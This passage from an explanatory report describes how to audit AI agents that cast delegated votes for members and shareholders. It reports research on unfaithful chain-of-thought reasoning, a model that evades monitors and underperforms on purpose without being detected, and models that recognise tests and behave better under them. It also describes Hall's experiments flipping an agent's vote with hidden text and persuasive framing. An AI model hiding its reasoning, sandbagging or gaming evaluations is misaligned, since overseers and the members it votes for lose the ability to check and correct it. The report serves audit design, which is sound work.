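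When a few holders dominate, the auditor may not need a random sample. Shekhar and colleagues note that an auditor who wants complete certainty should check the largest items first and stop when the rest are too small to matter. Here, wrong yes votes worth 40,000 tokens would produce a tie. Suppose the 50 largest yes voters hold 505,000 tokens and all confirm their votes. Those 50 interviews would establish that the motion passed, with no sampling error, because the remaining yes voters hold only 35,000 tokens between them and the motion would have passed even if all their votes were wrong.

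A large vote may be recorded under the name of someone voting for other people. A delegate with 100,000 tokens may be voting on behalf of 3,000 people, and a fund holds its shares for its savers. The auditor should then sample from those people, again in proportion to their tokens or savings. Some systems make this impossible. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes designs in which each voter privately passes an anonymous voting credential to her delegate. Neither the system nor the public learns who delegated to whom, so an auditor cannot trace a vote back to the person to interview.

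AI delegates could concentrate voting power further. Xia and colleagues warn that one capable agent could collect delegations from many users, including votes first delegated to someone else. A single mistake by that agent would affect the total as much as a mistake by a very large shareholder.

### Errors that all point the same way

Suppose a shared model misreads the fee motion for 1,500 members whose mandates mention costs, and votes yes for all of them when they wanted to vote no. Every other vote is correct. The agreement rate is again 85%, but only 3,900 members wanted the fee to rise, so the motion should have lost heavily.

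Independent errors would be far less likely to change the result. If each agent had a separate 15% chance of voting wrongly, wrong yes votes would outnumber wrong no votes by about 120, and by between 50 and 190 in 95% of cases. A tie would require a difference of 400, which would be almost impossible. An operator might use this kind of calculation to argue that 85% accuracy is good enough for a vote with an 8% margin, but that argument fails when the agents share a model, because it assumes independent errors.

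When an audit interviews a random sample of members, the only randomness comes from the draw, as Shekhar and colleagues point out. The risk limit therefore holds however the errors arose and however closely they are related. If 39% of members wanted a yes, the interviews would show it quickly, and the audit would have at most a 5% chance of confirming the result.

Shared errors undermine easier ways of gathering the evidence. An agent's good record on last year's motions is weak evidence of how well it voted on a motion whose wording confuses the model. The auditor also can't safely fill in silent members' answers with another language model's predictions. If both models mistake the repeal of a fee limit for a fee cut, the predictions will match the wrong votes and make them look right. The auditor can use the predictions to decide whom to interview or to reduce the variance of the estimate,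 as Shekhar and colleagues do with AI checks of company accounts, as long as people's own answers determine the result.

The auditor should also sort the interviews by model version and mandate wording to look for groups with a common fault. In the example, a sample of 400 would include about 60 of the 1,500 members whose agents misread the motion, and all 60 would disagree with their agents' votes. The auditor could then interview more members of that group. Lindeman and Stark allow auditors to add targeted samples like this to the random one, but the auditor must not treat the extra interviews as random draws in the calculation.

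### When the margin is too small to confirm

Some results are too close to check with a small sample. If the fee motion had passed by 5,050 to 4,950 and every agent had voted correctly, polling would take about 60,000 draws on average, so in practice the auditor would have to ask nearly everyone. Paper elections have the same problem. According to Lindeman and Stark, a comparison audit with a diluted margin of 0.2% and a 10% risk limit takes 2,400 ballots even if it finds no errors. But *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) notes that election officials can go straight to a full hand count at any time without raising the risk.

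A members' organisation has no equally reliable last resort, because some people will never answer. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report should describe the result as unconfirmed rather than wrong. It should also avoid the phrase "consistent with the reported outcome", which would mislead readers because a small sample is consistent with almost any outcome.

Suppose the organisation can afford to approach 420 members, and 400 answer. Of those, 211 (52.8%) wanted a yes. Leaving out the 20 who don't answer, *T* is about 1.8, so the evidence would meet a risk limit of 1/1.8, or about 55%, when the target was 5%. Counting the silent members as opponents gives support of 50.2%, and counting them as supporters gives 55.0%. Neither figure allows for sampling error. The auditor should publish all these figures, with the numbers of wrong yes and wrong no votes and an estimate of how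 many more interviews it would take to confirm the result.

The report should also give a range for true support. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks after every batch and stops when the answer looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *RiLACS* (2021) uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often the auditor looks. These are somewhat wider than ordinary intervals, but they let the auditor publish an updated range after each round and stop when the money runs out.

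For a confirmed result, *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) suggests saying that either the outcome is correct or something happened that had a probability no greater than the risk limit. The auditor of a delegated vote should also report which standard the interviews used, how many people did not answer and how the calculation treated them. The organisation should decide before voting opens what will happen if the result is not confirmed, such as whether members will vote again in person, because each side will favour the rule that suits it once it knows who won.

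## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be read

Interviews can show that 1,500 agents voted against their members' wishes, but not why. The operator can't be sure of fixing the cause before the next vote unless the auditor finds it. If a program applies written rules, the auditor can trace a wrong vote to the rule that caused it. A language model contains no such rule, because it combines the text of the motion and the mandate with billions of weights, and a large share of them affect every vote. An auditor with a full copy of the weights could repeat the calculation and still not know whether the size of the fee, the name of the sponsor or the order of the options decided the vote.

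Auditors could instead read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, called a *chain of thought*, which a voting agent can save with the ballot. Experiments since 2023 have found that this text is often not *faithful*, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer.

### What stated reasons reveal

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the new questions, and their explanations argued for (A) on its merits. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias. A voting agent could likewise favour whichever option the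 ballot lists first, while its log gave a sensible argument for that option and didn't mention the order.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.

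The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions that cannot both be answered yes, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

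*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the study tried only one kind of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's internal working may be more faithful than the explanation users see. An auditor should therefore ask for the full working, which providers of closed models often withhold. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes an argument that faithfulness tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

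Newer models may be harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model's *monitorability*, or how well observers can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline in monitorability covers most output lengths.

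Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes each word. This means more of the reasoning can happen outside the text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

OpenAI's findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This limit is less reassuring for votes, because deciding yes or no on a membership fee needs very little reasoning.

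A model's explanation is better evidence of how it decided when the decision is hard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that models nearly always worked through a hint in writing when it was too complicated to use otherwise. A model's stated reasons may therefore reveal more about its vote on a merger than about its vote on a fee.

Even for a simple vote, the auditor can use the agent's explanation to decide what to test. If an agent writes that a motion "cuts the fee" when it repeals a limit on the fee, the auditor can search the other 9,999 explanations for the same mistake. If the agent writes that it voted no because $120 is above the member's limit of $110, the auditor can change the $120 to $109 and see whether the vote changes. An explanation that suggests a fault justifies more tests, but a vote can still be wrong when its explanation looks fine.

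### Trial ballots

Voters in Fulton, Wisconsin, could spoil a ballot to check whether the machine had encrypted it correctly. Election researchers call this the *Benaloh challenge*, after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, who proposed it in 2006. It works because the machine has to commit to its encryption before the voter decides whether to challenge the ballot.

A members' organisation could use the same order. The day before voting closes, the operator publishes a commitment to every agent's vote. The auditor then picks some members at random, asks each how she wants to vote, and has the operator open her agent's vote for comparison. The opened votes don't count, so these members cast their own. No voting service appears to do this yet, and it would check only the motion being voted on.

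To test how the agent would vote on motions that nobody has proposed yet, the auditor can use a *trial ballot*, a test question that the agent cannot tell from a real vote. The auditor writes a mandate and a motion that together allow only one answer, and sends them through the usual channel. Before sending them, the auditor should have two people confirm that the answer is clear. Otherwise the auditor may blame the agent for a fault in the question.

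Invented members are a good way to hide the trials. The organisation keeps the membership list, so it can enrol 60 fictitious people months ahead, give each a clear mandate, and remove their ballots before the count. Their agents receive the real motion when everyone else's do. A made-up motion is easier to spot, because the operator can see that it reached 60 agents instead of 10,000. The auditor should publish a commitment to the list of invented members before voting opens, so that the organisation can't later discard real votes by claiming they were trials.

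If 5% of the agent's votes are wrong, 60 independent trials have about a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong vote, as with challenges to a voting machine. Detecting rarer faults takes many more trials.

| Share of votes that are wrong | Trials needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The relevant row for the fee vote is 4%, because 401 wrong yes votes out of 10,000 ballots would have reversed the result. Sixty trials would miss a fault of that size almost 9% of the time.

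Trials are independent only if they vary as much as real votes do. An agent might fail on every motion that contains a double negative, and one real motion in 20 might contain one. If the auditor tests the same six motions for each of ten invented members, that makes 60 trials, but the chance that at least one motion contains a double negative is only 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Using 60 different motions would raise that chance to about 95%.

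A working voting machine should never fail a challenge, so one failure proves that something is wrong. But even an honest voting agent will sometimes misread a motion and fail, so the auditor has to count failures and report a rate. Nine failures in 60 trials would suggest an error rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 26%.

### Changing one thing at a time

A *paired test* can show what a vote depends on. The auditor submits two versions of the same case that differ in one respect, and checks that the vote changes if it should and otherwise stays the same. In the table, a member's first priority is keeping the standard fee at $110 or less, and her second is keeping the clubhouse open. The original motion would raise the fee from $100 to $120 to save the clubhouse, so her agent should vote no.

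| Change | Correct vote | What the wrong vote would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Call the fee an "annual contribution" | No | The agent reacts to the wording |
| Reverse the motion: keep the fee at $100 and close the clubhouse | Yes | It tends to vote no, or misses the reversal |
| Replace the committee with an ordinary member as sponsor | No | It defers to authority, or resists it |
| Raise the fee to $109 instead of $120 | Yes | It rejects any increase and ignores her limit |
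| Change the limit in her mandate to $130 | Yes | It doesn't use that line of the mandate |

The correct answers depend on the mandate. If the member had told her agent to follow the committee, the sponsor ought to matter.

Votes can also change between runs of the same case, so the auditor should run each version several times and compare the effect of the edit with this variation. If an agent votes no in 19 of 20 runs on the original motion and in 18 of 20 on the reworded one, the rewording had no clear effect.

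Testing many motions helps separate a consistent influence from noise. Suppose an auditor adds a respected sponsor's name to 100 motions, and 14 votes change from no to yes while four change from yes to no. If the name had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The name probably influences the agent, and the net change is ten more yes votes.

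### Leaving the principal out

The auditor finds the model's default lean by submitting motions without a mandate. Each motion should appear in its original and reversed forms, because a model that votes yes on both tends to agree regardless of what is proposed. A lean isn't a fault in itself, but it shows how the agent is likely to vote when a mandate gives no useful guidance. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues found that long-term trustees moved towards the default lean.

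*AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, by the communications firm Kekst CNC, tested four AI services on proxy fights from 2023 to 2025. In a proxy fight, an activist investor puts up candidates against a company's own nominees for the board. On average, the AI services supported the company in 37% of contests, compared with 56% for the proxy adviser ISS and 55% for its competitor Glass Lewis. Perplexity supported companies most often, at 41%, and Gemini least often, at 23%. A fund that switched between these two services could change its votes without changing its policy.

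Repeating identical questions at different times and from different places changed a service's recommendation at least once in 38% of the contests. Repeated runs are therefore essential. The services also searched the web, and the reason they gave most often was the recommendation of ISS or Glass Lewis, so the results reflect both the models and what they found online. Kekst CNC advises companies on such contests and would gain business if boards started to worry about AI, but others can easily repeat its questions.

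### Andrew Hall's two agents

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, built two voting agents and then tried to mislead them, with results he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. The first was a personal agent based on Claude Opus 4.5. With Claude's help, he wrote down his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency, suspicion of concentrated power and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence.

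Hall chose a difficult test, a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. His stated preference for transparency favoured a yes vote, but his dislike of ideological proposals favoured a no. The agent recommended voting no, saying the issue was politically contested and not the company's business. Hall agreed with both the vote and the reasoning. He then added text that human readers would not see, and the agent recommended voting yes.

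The second agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, was meant to imitate ISS. Hall wrote instructions covering ISS's principles, such as accountable boards, shareholder rights and executive pay that reflects performance. He tested the agent on 35 real shareholder proposals, and with the right instructions it matched ISS's recommendations on over 90% of them. Small shifts in emphasis, such as from "long-term shareholder value" to "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the match rate.

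That result is promising but rests on few proposals. If the agent matched on 32 of the 35, the 95% interval for the match rate would run from about 78% to 97%. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions on the same proposals he used to measure the match, which would make the measured rate higher than the rate on new proposals. He doesn't report how often a simple rule, such as opposing every proposal, would have matched ISS. Because the instructions affect the match so much, an auditor has to test the agent again after any edit to them.

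Hall next tried to change the second agent's votes by reframing proposals in ways a reader could see. A model without the ISS instructions was easy to sway. The ISS agent was much harder to sway, which suggests that a detailed mandate gives some protection, but Hall did reverse one of its votes. The proposal asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS had opposed it, and at first the agent did too, on the grounds that the matter was one for management. Hall then added an "evaluation framework" section claiming that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major asset managers supported such ideas. The agent switched to voting for the proposal, although what it asked of Disney had not changed.

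He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. The experiment still works well as a paired test because the correct vote shouldn't have changed. He recommends instructing the agent to discount claims about who supports a proposal and concentrate on what the proposal would require. He also wants AI companies to warn users when a small change in wording would reverse a recommendation. An auditor could provide that warning by asking a neutral person to rewrite each motion in plain language and comparing the agent's votes on the two versions.

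Hall expects people who write proposals to start testing their wording on the main models, much as websites adjust their pages to rank well in search engines. If three AI systems controlled most proxy votes, an activist would need to learn how to influence only those three, which he compares with the present dominance of ISS and Glass Lewis. A successful phrase would also be more valuable because it would work on every agent that shared a model. Newer models may be harder to manipulate. OpenAI claims that Astra resists planted instructions much better than Sol, but Hall's Disney example used persuasion rather than a command, so an auditor should test resistance to both.

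### The Dutch test of voting advice

An outsider can learn a lot about a model without the operator's help. In October 2025, a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. Its researchers created fictitious voters from two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which compare users' opinions with the parties' positions. They then asked each chatbot which three parties best matched each voter.

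Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives the total number of profiles as 1,500, while Euronews (2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for 15 parties. The main results don't depend on which figure is right.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions exactly.

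If every party had the same number of typical supporters and the chatbots matched them all correctly, the two parties would come first in 2/15 of cases, or about 13%. In an ordinary survey, the parties' popularity might explain the gap between that share and the actual results, but here it had no effect on the number of profiles. However, typical supporters are easier to match than most real people, who hold mixtures of opinions. The voting aids' choice of questions also affects which party fits best. This kind of query test can show that the advice is skewed, but not whether training data, web searches or something else caused the skew.

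*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* used real people's opinions instead. The researchers took survey answers on three issues (taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy), each with a position *x* from 1 to 11 and an importance *w* from 1 to 5. If *z* is the party's position on the same scale, as judged by experts, the match between a voter and a party is

match = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|)

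A score of zero is a perfect match, and the score falls as the party's positions get further from the voter's, especially on the issues she cares about. For a voter with positions 7, 4 and 3 and importance scores 2, 5 and 4, a party at 8, 6 and 3 scores −(2 + 10 + 0) = −12, and one at 4, 4 and 5 scores −(6 + 0 + 8) = −14, so the formula recommends the first party. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did.

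Gemini did better when measured against how people had actually voted. For a slim majority, it recommended a party that was closer to their views on these issues than the one they had chosen, and the benefit was greatest for people with little formal education or interest in politics. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10% of cases. Three issues can't capture everything that matters to a voter, but the comparison suggests that a biased adviser may still improve on an uninformed choice. That wouldn't excuse a voting agent that favoured one party, because its errors would all push the result towards that party.

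The Dutch authority repeated its test before the municipal elections of March 2026 and added Claude. ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that a local party was the first choice in only 1% of the recommendations, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous elections. Past results are a rough benchmark, since they don't show which party matched each profile best. The chatbots could hardly name any local parties, so missing information is a likely cause of the low share. They declined to give advice in 7% of cases, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*.

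After the first test, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) opened talks with the large chatbot providers. Its briefing note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), also says that the ministry had no means of banning or regulating AI voting aids. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, considers a ban excessive because chatbots can help people who would never use a conventional voting aid. She proposes independent audits of the advice and of the companies' policies on it. The Dutch tests suggest that such audits could start with ordinary user access.

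### When the software recognises a test

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions only during it. An operator could do something similar by sending suspected trial ballots to a better model. Trials can also mislead when the operator is honest, because the model may respond differently to a question that looks like a test.

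Language models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model might recognise a trial ballot from clues such as unusually clear mandates, an organisation with no website, or a motion with no discussion attached.

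Before using the trials, the auditor can give another model 50 trial ballots and 50 real ones and ask it which are which. A model that was only guessing would usually get between 40 and 60 right. If the model gets 80, the auditor should rewrite the trials, preferably by making small changes to old motions and real mandates.

A paired test can measure whether an agent votes differently when it recognises a test. The auditor gives the agent two versions of the same case, only one of which contains an obvious sign of a test, such as a note that the ballot is part of an evaluation. If the agent follows its mandate more closely when the note is present, its results on recognisable tests overstate its compliance in ordinary votes.

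The auditor should also compare the trials with the interviews. Suppose an agent votes correctly in 190 of 200 trials (95%) but matches the interview answers of only 340 of 400 real members (85%). The gap is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agent may have recognized the trials as tests, but the trials may also have been easier, or some members may have given answers they didn't mean. To narrow down the cause, the auditor can copy the real members' mandates to invented members and check whether the agents vote the same way for both on the same motion.

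The Benaloh order avoids most of these difficulties because the auditor chooses which votes to check after the agent has committed to all of them. The agent could still distort the check by treating every vote as a possible test and behaving well throughout, but that would be good for the members.

### What each level of access allows

The Dutch authority needed only an ordinary user's access, but an auditor of a voting agent can learn more from logs and the model's weights.

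| Access | What it adds | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Trial ballots, paired tests and the default lean | Whether the same system cast members' real votes |
| Queries and logs | Real mandates, inputs, reasons and ballots, and a comparison of trials with real votes | Whether the log is complete, and what caused a vote |
| Weights, prompts and code | Unlimited private tests and experiments on the model's internal values | A full explanation of any one vote, and how the agent will handle unfamiliar motions |

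If the auditor can only query the system, the operator can see every test, limit the number, or change the system the day after the audit. With logs, the auditor can also find out which motions caused trouble for real members and build new paired tests around them. For example, if members whose mandates mention costs disagree with their agents unusually often, the auditor can remove the mention of costs from copies of their mandates and see whether the votes change. The auditor still needs the separate software checks to show that the declared model cast the real votes.

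Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that query access alone can't support a thorough audit. With access to the weights, an auditor can search systematically for wording that changes a vote, without alerting the operator. She can also test what causes a vote. Suppose the model votes differently on two versions of a motion that differ only in the sponsor. The auditor can copy the internal values from one layer of the first run into the same layer of the second. If the second vote changes to match the first, that layer carries information about the sponsor that affects the vote. Repeating this for other layers shows where the influence enters.

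The same kind of access helps auditors check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved somewhat worse. Its ordinary test results had therefore probably made it look slightly better than it was. This experiment can't be run through a chat window, and few outside auditors can run it on a closed model.

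A members' association can usually find faults that affect many votes, such as a misread phrase or a bias towards the committee, using only queries and logs. An organisation that votes on large sums should choose an open model or negotiate access to the weights before signing the contract. Both should keep the auditor's trial ballots secret and replace some of them every year, because an operator that learns their contents can train its agent to pass the audit.

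## Letting principals see, override and reverse a vote

An audit checks a sample of votes, so most members will never hear from an auditor. They need a way to find out for themselves if their agents have misread a motion, preferably before the vote counts. A delegated vote is *contestable* if the principal has notice of the vote, a reason for it that she can dispute, the power to change it in time, and a remedy if an error is found later.

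Public voting on a blockchain lets a token holder see how her delegate voted, but if she can't replace the vote, she can only object to it. Members who can override a vote also need to know that it is under way.

A principal can dispute the reason given for a vote only if it makes claims she can check. "This motion conflicts with your values" is too vague to check. "The motion raises the standard fee to $120, and your mandate sets a limit of $110" makes one claim about the motion and one about the mandate. She can reject either, or reply that her limit is out of date. The stated reason may not have produced the vote, but she can still judge whether it justifies the vote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes something similar for online debates. Software would trace each clause of a group statement to its sources and let participants contest how the clause represents them.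 People would give the final approval.

### One vote from preview to correction

No voting service appears to offer all the steps described here, although some offer several.

On day 8 the agent sends a *preview*, which gives the motion in plain words, the vote it intends to cast and the reason. The operator has to decide who gets one. Sending every member a preview of every vote leaves nobody out, but a member whose agent votes 200 times a year would spend almost seven hours reading them at two minutes each, and she would probably stop long before that.

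If the agent asks the principal only when it is unsure, it saves her attention for cases where her mandate gives no clear answer. The agent could make the decision 20 times and ask her if fewer than 18 runs agree. But a model that mistakes the repeal of a fee limit for a fee cut may make the same mistake in all 20 runs and never ask. The agent could instead ask only about high-stakes votes, such as elections and fee rises above 10%. This rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and an auditor can easily check that the agent followed it. However, it misses errors in smaller votes, and a committee that wanted a 20% fee rise could avoid triggering it by proposing two rises of just under 10%.

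A sensible default is to ask members about all high-stakes votes, all uncertain ones, and a random 2% of the rest. If the fee motion fell into the last group, 200 members would get a question about it. They should answer before they see the agent's vote. If half of them reply and 4% of the agents' votes are wrong, there is about a 98% chance that at least one reply will reveal an error.

The preview opens an *objection window*, which here runs until day 13. For routine votes, the agent can reasonably cast its vote if she doesn't reply. For uncertain ones, it should hold the ballot until she does, and for high-stakes ones it should also try a second channel, such as a text message. If she still doesn't answer, it has to follow the default in her mandate. If that default is to abstain and 1,400 members don't reply, the number of missing votes will exceed the 800-vote margin. If the agent changes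 its decision after the preview, it has to send a new preview, because her approval covered a different vote.

A member should be able to override any vote, whether or not the agent asked her about it, and without giving a reason. Asking her to confirm every override would catch slips, but it adds a step just when people are likely to give up. The operator could ask for confirmation only when the request comes from an unfamiliar device or moves a large block of votes. Keeping the override open until voting closes also makes previews less useful to vote buyers, because a member can show one to a buyer and then change her vote.

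If the voting system lets a later ballot replace an earlier one, the agent can vote early and avoid the risk of an outage on the last day. Otherwise it should wait until the objection window closes. Requiring the principal's approval before every vote would turn the agent into an adviser, which makes sense for a merger but not for the date of the summer party. When the agent is unsure how she would vote, requiring approval is worthwhile only if she would rather abstain than risk the wrong vote.

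Every vote should produce a *receipt*, because producing one takes almost no resources. The member's own software should compare the receipt with the preview and alert her if they differ. It can also draw her attention to receipts for uncertain and high-stakes votes. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) argues that if few voters check a printed ballot in their hands, even fewer will look up a record on a website days later. The paper gives no data on this, but it seems a safe assumption.

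Each receipt should include a link for making a complaint. The agent should ask "Was this right?" only after uncertain or high-stakes votes, because asking after every vote would annoy people. The final step is correction, which may mean changing the vote, the mandate and any other votes with the same fault. The agent should always ask before changing the mandate, however small the change, because a misunderstood correction would affect every later vote.

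### Habermolt's absent users

HABERMOLT, the website where AI agents debate for absent users, offers the best available evidence on whether people use such powers. Each agent builds a profile of its user through casual conversation, asking one question at a time and saving whatever seems meaningful. A user can send her agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews her about the topic. Otherwise the agent works alone on a schedule she sets. It looks through the open debates, which she may not know exist, picks those it judges it has enough information for, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for each. Its instructions forbid hedging but tell it to say when the profile gives no clear signal.

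By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote alone and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software scored 0.747, so the tendencies of a single model probably don't explain the similarity.

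The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, while the site's agents wrote 766 alone. People who agree to an interview may also have more distinctive views, and an opinion can be both ordinary and accurate. Still, the gap suggests that agents often joined debates while knowing little about their users' views on the topic. Operators that let an agent decide when to ask its user risk the same problem.

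Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. To bring users back, the site sends a weekly email. A language model scores each action the user hasn't reviewed for the risk that it misrepresents her, and the email puts the riskiest action first, with a link to the page where she can change it. This makes good use of her limited time, but the model scores risk by comparing the action with the agent's stored profile. If the profile misrepresents what she said in the interview, the opinion will contain the same mistake and may get a low risk score.

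A few users argued with their agents. Low and colleagues describe 12 such exchanges, of which nine ended with a saved rewrite and three with the user giving up. Users mostly objected that a claim was too strong, that the agent had left out part of their view, or that the prose was too hard to read. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Another objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still backed world government, and the user gave up. A yes-or-no ballot would be simpler for a user to correct than a written argument.

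Most saved corrections also updated the profile, which changed what the agent would write in future but not the opinions it had already contributed to similar debates. The user would have to find and edit those one by one, and a more active agent would leave more of them to fix. A voting agent might have cast 30 earlier votes based on one wrong line in its mandate.

In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, two of the site's builders, write that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them. They attribute this partly to low stakes, since few people will check an agent when the debate changes nothing. Members who face a higher bill may be more attentive, but research on voting machines gives reason to doubt this.

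### Voters and altered printouts

A ballot-marking device prints the choices a voter makes on a touchscreen, and the voter is supposed to check the printout before feeding it into a scanner. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2019), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether people do. They set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and programmed the machines to change the vote in one of the 13 contests on every printout. They tried different prompts on 241 participants.

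| Prompt | Participants | Looked at the printout for two seconds or more | Told a poll worker about an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, "the paper ballot is the official record" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, "Have you carefully reviewed each selection?" | 31 | 39% | 13% |
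| List of candidates to vote for, plus the "official record" statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| List of candidates to vote for, plus the "reviewed" question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Without any prompt, six of 91 people reported the error. Signs and early reminders did not raise reporting. Prompts after printing seemed to help, but only the list combined with the question raised reporting by more than chance could easily explain. The participants who had a list were voting for candidates the researchers had chosen, so they may have checked more carefully than they would have for their own choices.

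In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore tested whether voters miss changes on ballots printed by a ballot-marking device (BMD) because they don't examine the printout or because they examine it without noticing the changes. Among 108 participants in Houston, 44% of those who got reminders examined the printout, compared with 2% of those who didn't. Of the 25 people who examined it, 19 noticed at least one change. In a follow-up study, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022), Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told 64 people to search their printouts for errors and let them keep a list of their choices. These participants missed three of about 224 altered contests.

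The main problem therefore seems to be that people don't look at the printout, but a quick look is evidently not enough to catch errors either. In Ann Arbor, 23 of the 25 people who heard that the paper was the official record looked at it, but only four reported an error. *MERGE* notes that scientists still disagree about whether voters check these printouts accurately enough for audits to rely on them.

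Voters in real elections also spend little time checking their ballots. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained a study in which observers timed more than 4,000 Georgia voters in 2020. About half looked at their printouts for at least one second, and 19% looked for more than five seconds. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* cites a 2018 study of a polling place where half the voters didn't inspect their ballots and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. The careful checkers in Houston, by contrast, took almost a minute to check five contests.

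Some voters don't realise there is anything left to check. Center for Civic Design (2023) found that voters had no strong habit of verifying printed ballots. Many thought the machine had already recorded their vote, according to its summary, *How voters review and verify ballots*. Telling people what can go wrong helps. In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), which tested a kiosk for an online voting system, 10% of participants told the facilitator when the kiosk misbehaved, and 47% did so after watching a video about security.

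A voting agent's preview could use what worked in these studies. It should appear after the agent has decided but before the vote is final, include a warning that agents sometimes misread motions, and show the member's own priorities beside the vote so she can compare them.

### What silence is worth

Operators may be tempted to count every member who doesn't object as satisfied. Suppose 15% of the agents' votes are wrong, and members object to a wrong vote as rarely as unprompted voters in Ann Arbor reported an altered ballot, 6.6% of the time. If nobody objects to a correct vote, only about 1% of members will complain. The operator could truthfully announce that 99% of members raised no objection. But the share of wrong votes among the silent members would be

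(0.15 × 0.934) / (0.15 × 0.934 + 0.85) = 14.1%

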